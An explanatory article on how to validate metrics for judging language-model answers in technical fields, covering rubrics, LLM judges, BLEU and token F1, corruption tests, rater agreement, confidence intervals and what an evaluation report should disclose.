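A rubric lists what any good response must contain, rather than showing one good response as a reference answer does. Practising engineers wrote the other 44 of Google's tasks and their rubrics. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to check a cost estimate against the drainage drawings before it goes to the broker who arranges the contractor's bond. The agent has to find the errors and write a memo with the corrected figures.

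Each item in the rubric is a yes/no question about the finished file, for example whether the memo gives the corrected subtotal as $1,303,717.70. Items on key numbers have a high weight, such as 10, and items on presentation have a weight of 1. The score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight. The 44 tasks have 941 items, or about 21 each.

A rubric allows any wording and shows which requirement the answer failed, but an answer with a fatal error can still get a high total. Suppose a rubric has four items with a weight of 10 and 17 with a weight of 1. A memo whose only fault is a wrong subtotal, one of the items weighted 10, scores 47/57, or 0.82. If that error makes the memo unusable, a correct subtotal should be a condition for passing, like the hard constraints in the design tasks.

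Rubrics also measure only what their writers thought to include. If the memo includes an invented site inspection and no item covers unsupported statements, the error doesn't lower the score. Han and colleagues also point out that two wiring schedules can pass every check while one costs over 20% more to install, so their program-checked tasks measure cost as well.

### How LLM judges work

Having engineers decide whether an answer meets each item is expensive, but an LLM judge can do it instead. The judge is given the question, the answer, grading instructions and usually a reference or rubric. It may return a verdict, a mark on a scale, or a choice between two answers. It can recognise that 1 MPa is 10 bar and read a twenty-page report in seconds, but it can also give a confident verdict on something it doesn't understand.

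Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, tested judges on daily drilling reports from the oil industry. A system wrote sentences for these reports from sensor data, and human experts provided the ratings against which the team compared the judges. The judges worked under three protocols:

- A simple prompt asked for one overall score.
- A detailed prompt listed eight weighted criteria and asked the judge to combine them into a score itself.
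- In the protocol that the team proposes, the judge applied the same criteria and a separate program did the arithmetic.

The detailed criteria brought large judges closer to the experts, and the advantage over the simple prompt grew with model size. Small judges lost track of numbers and technical terms even with the criteria, and the added structure amplified their mistakes. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* reports that only models with at least 70 billion parameters handled the field's constraints, but that changes to the prompt or the arithmetic caused large shifts in the larger judges' reliability.

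The criteria deserve the same scrutiny as any other score. Half the weight goes to whether the main operation matches. In the team's sample, the reference describes lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet. The generated sentence describes the same operation but gives a 12½-inch hole and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet. A judge that followed the weights would give it at least half the marks despite the wrong numbers.

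### Judges and overlap scores on technical documentation

de Souza, Nikolaev and Koponen (2025), in *Generative AI for Technical Writing*, compared a judge directly with overlap scores. Three models wrote 72 answers about a Nokia product for programming mobile networks. A professional technical writer deducted points for errors, and GPT-4 scored the same answers for correctness. The table shows how closely each score was associated with the writer's.

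| Score | Association with the writer's score |
|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.27 |
| Token recall | 0.20 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.14 |
| BLEU | −0.33 |

The writer's ratings were more closely associated with the judge's scores than with token recall or ROUGE-L, but the difference is small for 72 answers and one rater. The negative figure for BLEU is hard to interpret, and it doesn't show that the writer preferred answers with low BLEU scores. The team's method estimates the association between two scores after accounting for all the others. Because BLEU, ROUGE-L and token recall measure nearly the same thing, the method may divide their shared association among them in odd ways.

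The judge would also have misled somebody choosing between the two cheaper models. Both the writer and the judge ranked GPT-4 first, but the writer ranked GPT-3.5 above Mistral's 7B model and the judge ranked them the other way round.

In one example, a judge didn't follow its own scale. An answer explained, with working code, how to connect a device to a network slice, a reserved part of a mobile network. The writer gave it 1.0. The judge called it relevant and correct, noted that it didn't say the slice must already be active, and gave it 0.25. On the judge's scale, a relevant and correct answer gets 0.75 and one with major errors gets 0.25. The judge almost always gave one of those two marks across all 72 answers, so a single mistake could change an answer's mark by half the scale.

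### Where judges go wrong

A language model judge is least reliable where it lacks the knowledge to check its verdict. *DTScribe* found reason to think that its judge misread specialised terms and complex technical relationships, and may have favoured polished writing. Because the judge's settings made its output repeatable, it could give the same mistaken verdict every time. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) asked subject experts and language models to choose between pairs of answers. Agreement between the experts and the models varied with the field and the type of task, so high agreement in one field is weak evidence that a judge will be reliable in another.

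Evaluators can avoid some of this ignorance by choosing what material to give the judge. Kumar and colleagues varied only this material on seven public tests, with three judges whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten. The choice of material mattered more than the choice of judge. On instruction-following and question-answering tasks, when a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that lacked the relevant material, the revised answers were worse than the originals. About a tenth of the source text provided almost all of the benefit. For a question about wheelbase, this suggests giving the judge the wheelbase rule and the dimensioned drawing, even if it can't process the whole rulebook.

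### What is known about 2026 judges

Recent judges are much more repeatable than the GPT-4 example might suggest. When Han and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 1,159 attempts, it gave the same verdict as before on 98.7% of rubric items. With about 21 items per task, roughly one verdict changed for every four attempts, but the average score didn't change. Two other judges, Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 95.8% and 95.5% of items.

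The choice of judge had a small effect on the results. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Claude Opus 5.5 as judge on the rubric tasks, Gemini's score rose by 3.6 points and Claude's by 1.3. The 2.3-point difference combines any bias each judge had towards its own work, and the data can't separate the two. Averaged over all 85 tasks, this would amount to about 1.2 points, or half of Claude's lead over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It wouldn't matter when comparing against a model that scores 30 points lower. For a close contest, the judge should come from a company that has no model in the test.

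Judging was easy here in one respect, because engineers had already reduced each task to narrow questions with stated answers. Judges agree less when they mark whole answers. *Free-Text Evaluation of LLMs for 5G Domain Knowledge and Fault Analysis* (Sengupta, Chatzimiltis and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models to mark whole answers about mobile networks as right or wrong. Agreement between pairs of judges ranged from 86% to 99%. But on one set of 100 fault diagnoses by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 accepted 82 and each Gemini judge accepted about 94.

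The 86% agreement on that set is also only about 8 points above chance, since two judges that accepted 82 and 94 of the 100 answers at random would agree on about 78. Nearly all of the 14 disagreements were answers that GPT-5.5 rejected and Gemini accepted, which suggests that GPT-5.5 was consistently stricter. A claim-level comparison would show whether the judges disagreed about the cause, the remedy or a missing detail, which a single verdict doesn't show.

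The two Gemini judges agreed with each other on at least 95% of answers in every test. Sengupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the judges' shared training, so the second Gemini judge adds less independent evidence than a judge from another company would. The team told the judges to rely mainly on their own knowledge of telecom standards and to treat the reference as a guide. If all three judges had learned the same wrong value for a setting, they would all mark the correct answer wrong. High agreement makes a result repeatable, but only a comparison with qualified engineers can show whether the verdicts are right.

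## Testing a metric against experts before relying on it

Anyone who plans to rely on a metric, whether BLEU, a value checker or an LLM judge, has to test it on answers from the field in question. A corruption test should come first, because it can rule out a metric in an afternoon. A metric that passes must then agree with experts on real answers.

### The corruption test

For each reference answer, the evaluator writes a correct paraphrase and a copy with one wrong value, unit, term or negation. The evaluator then uses the metric to score both against the reference and counts how often the wrong copy scores higher. The table shows six invented pump-manual sentences, scored by token F1 with SQuAD's normalisation.

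| Reference | Correct paraphrase | F1 | Wrong copy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the filter after 500 hours of operation. | Change the filter when it has run for 500 hours. | 0.38 | Replace the filter after 5000 hours of operation. | 0.86 |
| Set the pump to deliver 20 litres per minute. | The pump should be set to 1.2 cubic metres per hour. | 0.44 | Set the pump to deliver 20 litres per second. | 0.88 |
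| Fill the gearbox with mineral oil. | Use mineral oil in the gearbox. | 0.60 | Fill the gearbox with synthetic oil. | 0.80 |
| The pump must not run dry. | Never let the pump run dry. | 0.60 | The pump must run dry. | 0.89 |
| Switch off the motor before the fan. | Switch off the fan after the motor. | 0.80 | Switch off the fan before the motor. | 1.00 |
| Maximum speed: 1450 rpm | The maximum speed is 1450 rpm. | 0.89 | Maximum speed: 1540 rpm | 0.75 |

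Token F1 scores the wrong copy higher in five of the six cases. A program that converts units and compares values would choose correctly for the filter, the flow rate and the speed, but it couldn't distinguish the two versions of the other three sentences. The evaluator should count these ties separately, since they show which errors need another check.

This comparison puts overlap scores at a disadvantage because the wrong copy keeps the reference's wording. To test whether a metric detects the error at all, the evaluator can put the same error into the paraphrase and compare the two paraphrases. Token F1 then scores the correct version higher for the filter, the oil and the speed. It gives both versions the same score for the motor and the fan because it ignores word order, and for a flow rate changed from 1.2 to 12 because SQuAD's rules delete the decimal point. It scores "Let the pump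 run dry" (0.67) higher than "Never let the pump run dry" (0.60) because "never" isn't in the reference, so leaving it out raises precision.

A real test needs dozens of pairs for each type of error. Even if the metric never scores the wrong copy above the paraphrase in 50 pairs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. Someone who knows the field should also confirm that each paraphrase is right and each wrong copy is wrong.

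### A corruption test with 1,031 errors

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Three experts first read machine translations of 150 passages to find the errors that mislead scholars, such as a dropped subject or a duke translated as a king. The team then put one such error at a time into other translations, and made harmless changes to some of them for comparison. Two annotators who checked a sample agreed on only 67% of their verdicts, so clean pairs are hard to construct. The final set has 1,031 pairs with errors and 334 with harmless changes.

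Every metric scored the original higher than an unrelated translation and higher than the same words in random order, but this is a very easy test. Joining the two halves of a Chinese name, which turned "Zhong Yong" into "Zhongyong", lowered the BLEU score more than seven of the eight kinds of error did. The exception was translating into modern Chinese instead of English.

Quinjica and colleagues also conclude that BLEU scored translations with a missing subject or object higher than the originals, but their figures don't establish this. They standardised the changes in score within each metric, which normally means subtracting that metric's average change, so a negative figure can mean the score fell by less than average. The translations into Chinese probably caused such large falls that the falls from most other errors were below average. Counting how often each metric scored the wrong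 version higher would have avoided the problem.

### Collecting expert ratings

Experts should rate answers from the models that the evaluator wants to compare, preferably answers to the same questions. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the metric scored it. The sample also needs enough bad answers, which the botanical study lacked. The evaluator can deliberately include more, as long as they disclose this when publishing the results.

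At least two qualified people should rate each answer independently. The rating form needs a place for every error that matters, because raters may notice a fault and not record it. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with ten professional translators. Some of the documents came from one translation system, while others mixed passages from several. The translators scored each passage out of 100 and marked its errors. The average score was 86.1 for the single-system documents and 86.9 for the mixed ones.

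Yet raters could easily see the inconsistency. When the team showed three raters both versions of a text and asked which was the work of a single translator, they chose the consistent one in 87.3% of trials. The usual form had no place to record the problem. Similarly, a form that scores a maintenance procedure step by step could miss that steps 2 and 7 use different names for the same valve.

### How far the raters agree

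As with the LLM judges, some of the raters' agreement will be due to chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If two engineers each accept 80 of 100 answers and their verdicts match on 86, compared with about 68 by chance, kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.86 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.56$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

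Values for translation are often lower than that. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) reports 0.31 for technology texts and 0.37 for biomedical ones. Expertise helps somewhat. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), kappa for English–German was 0.33 among translators and 0.27 among other raters, but the two groups were level for English–Russian.

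Disagreement between raters limits the correlation that any metric can reach. If two raters' scores correlate at *r* and their mistakes are independent, even a perfect metric's correlation with the average of *k* raters would be only

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}}$$

If individual experts' ratings correlate with each other at *r* = 0.5, the limit on a metric's correlation with those ratings is 0.71 for one rater, 0.82 for the average of two and 0.89 for the average of four. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) found that, as expected, every metric's correlation rose with the number of raters combined.

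Averaging two engineers' ratings works for matters of opinion, such as how clear an explanation is, but not for factual errors. If an answer gives the wrong torque and only one engineer notices, they might rate it 1 and 5, and the average of 3 would reflect neither the answer's quality nor either engineer's opinion. The engineers should first rate answers separately, so that the evaluator can measure their agreement, and then settle factual disagreements by checking the manual.

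Cheaper, non-expert raters may also make the metric look better than it is. Oliva and colleagues cite a comparison across 20 datasets in which language models consistently agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and a study of weather forecasts in which most overlap scores did too.

### How uncertain a correlation is

BLEU's correlation with accuracy in the botanical study was 0.22, from 100 answers. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert the correlation *r* to a quantity *z* whose uncertainty depends only on the number of answers *n*:

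$$z = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For *r* = 0.22 and *n* = 100, *z* is 0.22 and its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.42, which converts back to correlations of about 0.02 to 0.40. BLEU could therefore be almost useless for this task or moderately informative. With 400 answers and the same *r*, the correlation interval would be 0.12 to 0.31.

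This formula assumes that scores and ratings roughly follow bell curves, which ratings from 1 to 5 often don't. A bootstrap avoids the assumption. The program draws 100 answers at random from the 100 in the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two metrics, the program calculates both correlations on each draw and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the sample doesn't show which metric is better.

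### Why a metric can rank systems and still fail on single answers

Suppose a metric gives correct answers an average score of 0.60 and wrong answers 0.45, but differences in wording make the scores within each group vary, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If we pick one correct and one wrong answer at random, the correct one scores higher only about 70% of the time. This makes the metric too unreliable for deciding whether to release a particular answer.

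Suppose model A gets 80% of questions right and model B gets 60%. Their expected average scores on the metric are 0.57 and 0.54. On a test of 500 questions, most of the variation from wording cancels out, and A scores higher about 99% of the time. The metric ranks these two models reliably even though it often misjudges single answers.

Variation cancels out only if it is unrelated to the model. Suppose each of B's scores is 0.05 higher because its style resembles that of the references. B's average is then 0.59, so A comes first in only about 7% of tests with 500 questions. A larger test makes the wrong ranking more likely, and with 2,000 questions A would almost never come first. Something like this probably happened with the race-car rules, where Gemini's short explanations scored as well as GPT-4o's even though Gemini's verdicts were much worse.

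An evaluator should report how well a metric agrees with experts on both whole systems and single segments, since a metric that does well at one may not do well at the other. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking translation systems, but baseline metrics that used a reference translation beat them on single segments.

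Correlations calculated across systems tend to look high because they rest on few data points. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between BLEU and human ratings, but it comes from only seven sets of output, so the 95% interval is about 0.65 to 0.99. The team also chose the languages to cover a range of BLEU scores, and a few very good and very bad systems can produce a high correlation even if the metric can't rank those in between. Oliva and colleagues cite evidence that correlations weaken among the best systems and among systems of similar quality, which are usually the ones an evaluator has to choose between.

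### When most ratings are near the top

A correlation also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If half the answers in a sample are correct, the invented metric's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with correctness. If 95% are correct, the correlation falls to 0.16, although the metric scores correct and wrong answers exactly as before. Two studies can report very different correlations for the same metric because one tested better models.

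A correct answer has a 70% chance of outscoring a wrong one in both samples, so this probability is useful to report alongside the correlation. Estimating it still requires more than a few wrong answers.

### Translation metrics outside the news

Most modern translation metrics are neural networks trained on people's ratings of translations, many of them from news. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested such metrics on biomedical texts and found that their lead over BLEU and similar scores shrank, though one of them was still the best metric overall. Also training it on 1,000 biomedical ratings raised its correlation with people's judgements from 0.287 to 0.313, and using 6,000 ratings raised it to 0.328.

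That comparison used BLEU as a fixed yardstick for both fields. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) reanalysed part of the data in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* and found that BLEU's own performance changes with the field. On English–Russian biomedical texts, it was nearly 20 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that called every pair of translations equally good. On news, it was only slightly better. The difference is probably because biomedical texts are more literal and formulaic. On the Chinese–English texts, many translations had no marked errors, and no metric consistently beat the baseline.

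The main experiment used the same translation systems and raters in every field. Six systems translated English news, documents from the European Medicines Agency, and log entries by shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants. The raters marked errors in the German, Korean and Chinese translations, producing 18,800 annotations. The metrics in this experiment use no reference translation, so the results don't cover BLEU.

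To measure agreement, the team took pairs of translations of the same text and calculated the share that two raters, or a rater and a metric, ranked in the same order. The table shows the results for German.

| Comparison | News | Medicines documents |
|---|---|---|
| One rater with another | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Average of two raters with average of two others | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Metrics with one rater | 0.54 | 0.50 |
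| Metrics with the average of four raters | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The metrics seem to match a single rater's scores nearly as well as a second rater does. Averaging the ratings removes some of the raters' noise and reveals a gap between the metrics and human raters, especially for the medicines documents. Averaging the scores of four metrics brought no meaningful improvement, which suggests that the metrics make the same mistakes. Evaluators shouldn't count agreement among BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore as three independent confirmations.

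The gap was largest for the plant logs. On single segments, the best metric was only about 0.04 behind the raters. As the team averaged scores over larger groups of segments from the same translation system, agreement between raters approached 1.0 while the metrics stayed at around 0.8. Averaging also revealed a weakness in testing on single segments, where an LLM judge did no better than a baseline that didn't use the English original. With groups of six, the judge was about 0.08 ahead.

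Schmidt and colleagues recommend comparing how well a metric agrees with human raters to how well the raters agree with each other, under the same conditions. This is sound advice, but raters can agree and still be wrong. The German raters were students with experience of marking linguistic errors, and the study doesn't describe them as chemists. If a fluent translation used the wrong name for a piece of equipment, they might all have missed it.

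### Whether the test measures the right ability

A metric can match expert ratings on every question and still support a false claim if the questions are wrong for the purpose. Such a test has low construct validity, which is the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. The table shows how those benchmarks scored answers.

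| Scoring method | Used at all | Only method used |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Partial credit against a fixed answer | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| LLM judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

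The reviewers covered leading conferences, so they would have missed many benchmarks from engineering journals. They also used a language model to screen the candidate articles, and report an F1 of 84% for this step on a sample of 50. Recall would be more informative than F1 here, as with the lists of race-car rules.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which apply to a technical test as follows:

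- Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately. Finding a rule and applying it are different skills.
- Measure nothing else. A strict answer format can lower the score of a model that knows the answer, and so can the program that reads the answers.
- Choose questions that represent the whole task, not just those that are easy to obtain.
- If the questions come from an older test, state its weaknesses and compare the results.
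- Check whether models may have seen the questions in training, and keep some unpublished.
- Report the sample size and the uncertainty of every main score.
- Analyse the errors to see whether they reflect the ability or something else.
- Explain why the score supports the claim.

One way to check whether a metric measures something other than what it is meant to measure is to correlate it with answer length. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). If BLEU correlates more strongly with length than with the engineers' ratings, it is mainly measuring length.

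### When BLEU or F1 is enough

Overlap scores work well when only one wording is acceptable, as when a model has to quote a numbered rule. Exact match can then detect changed digits that barely lower F1. Oliva and colleagues likewise consider overlap scores most useful for short factual texts and for output that must closely match the reference.

Suppose every alarm message must follow a fixed template, such as "Pump 3 stopped at 14:05, cause: bearing temperature", where only the pump, time and cause change. A correct message then scores 1, so any lower score means there is an error. Comparing the three fields directly would also show what the error is.

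Overlap is also useful for regression checks, which test whether an update has changed a system that already works. The evaluator runs the same questions before and after the update and uses the old answers as references. BLEU then measures how much the answers have changed, rather than how good they are. If the average is 0.97, few answers have changed much, and an engineer can read the lowest-scoring ones. A program should also list every answer in which a number has changed or a "not" has been added or removed, because such an answer could still score 0.98. If the model's answers vary between runs, the evaluator needs to run the old version twice to see how much change is normal.

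A large score difference between two similar systems is usually meaningful. If two versions of the same model get the same prompt and write answers of similar length and style, but one scores 0.60 and the other 0.30, the lower-scoring version probably has a problem. Small differences aren't worth interpreting, as Evtikhiev and colleagues found for generated code. Even when the difference is large, somebody should read a few dozen answers from each system, because a change in layout can lower BLEU as much as a loss of accuracy.

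Classification F1 is enough when a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm and the test set has a realistic share of each class.

### The case for keeping them

Anyone can recalculate a BLEU score in ten years and get the same number, if the texts and the script survive. The company behind an LLM judge may change or withdraw it long before then. Overlap scores also cost almost nothing, so a team can score 100,000 answers after every small change to a system, which no panel of engineers could do. An answer doesn't score higher because it comes from a particular company's model, sounds confident or asserts that it is correct. An evaluator can also trace an odd score to individual words.

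These advantages justify keeping overlap scores as a quick warning and for comparison with older results, but they don't make the scores neutral. BLEU favours the model whose wording is closest to the references, which another language model may have written. Any fixed program also has most of these advantages. A script that converts units and compares torques is just as repeatable and needs little more computation, and it doesn't score 52 Nm above a paraphrase. Repeatability is therefore a reason to write more such checks, and to use overlap scores where none is possible.

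### What to disclose

A published evaluation that uses an overlap score should state:

- the script and its version, and for BLEU the longest n-gram, the smoothing and the way the program splits text into words
- the normalisation, especially what happens to decimal points, minus signs, capitals and units
- whether "F1" counts words or labels, and how the evaluator averaged it
- how many references each question has, who wrote them and who checked them
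- the number of questions and a 95% interval for each main score
- the results of the corruption test, by type of error
- the raters' qualifications, their agreement with each other and the metric's correlation with their ratings.

Much of this fits into a few lines, as in this invented example: "We used token F1 from the SQuAD version 1.1 script, changed to keep decimal points and minus signs. The test has 400 questions with one reference each, written by one pump engineer and checked by another. The mean score was 0.71 (0.68 to 0.74). The metric gave the higher score to the wrong copy in 31 of 60 pairs. Its correlation with the average rating of two engineers was 0.30 on 150 answers (0.15 to 0.44)." A reader can quickly see that this score shouldn't be used to decide whether a fitter receives an answer.

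The evaluation report should also include examples of the metric's mistakes, chosen by a fixed rule so that the evaluator can't pick harmless ones. The ten wrong answers with the highest scores and the ten correct answers with the lowest would be enough. An engineer who reads those twenty answers will quickly see whether the mistakes matter for the job.
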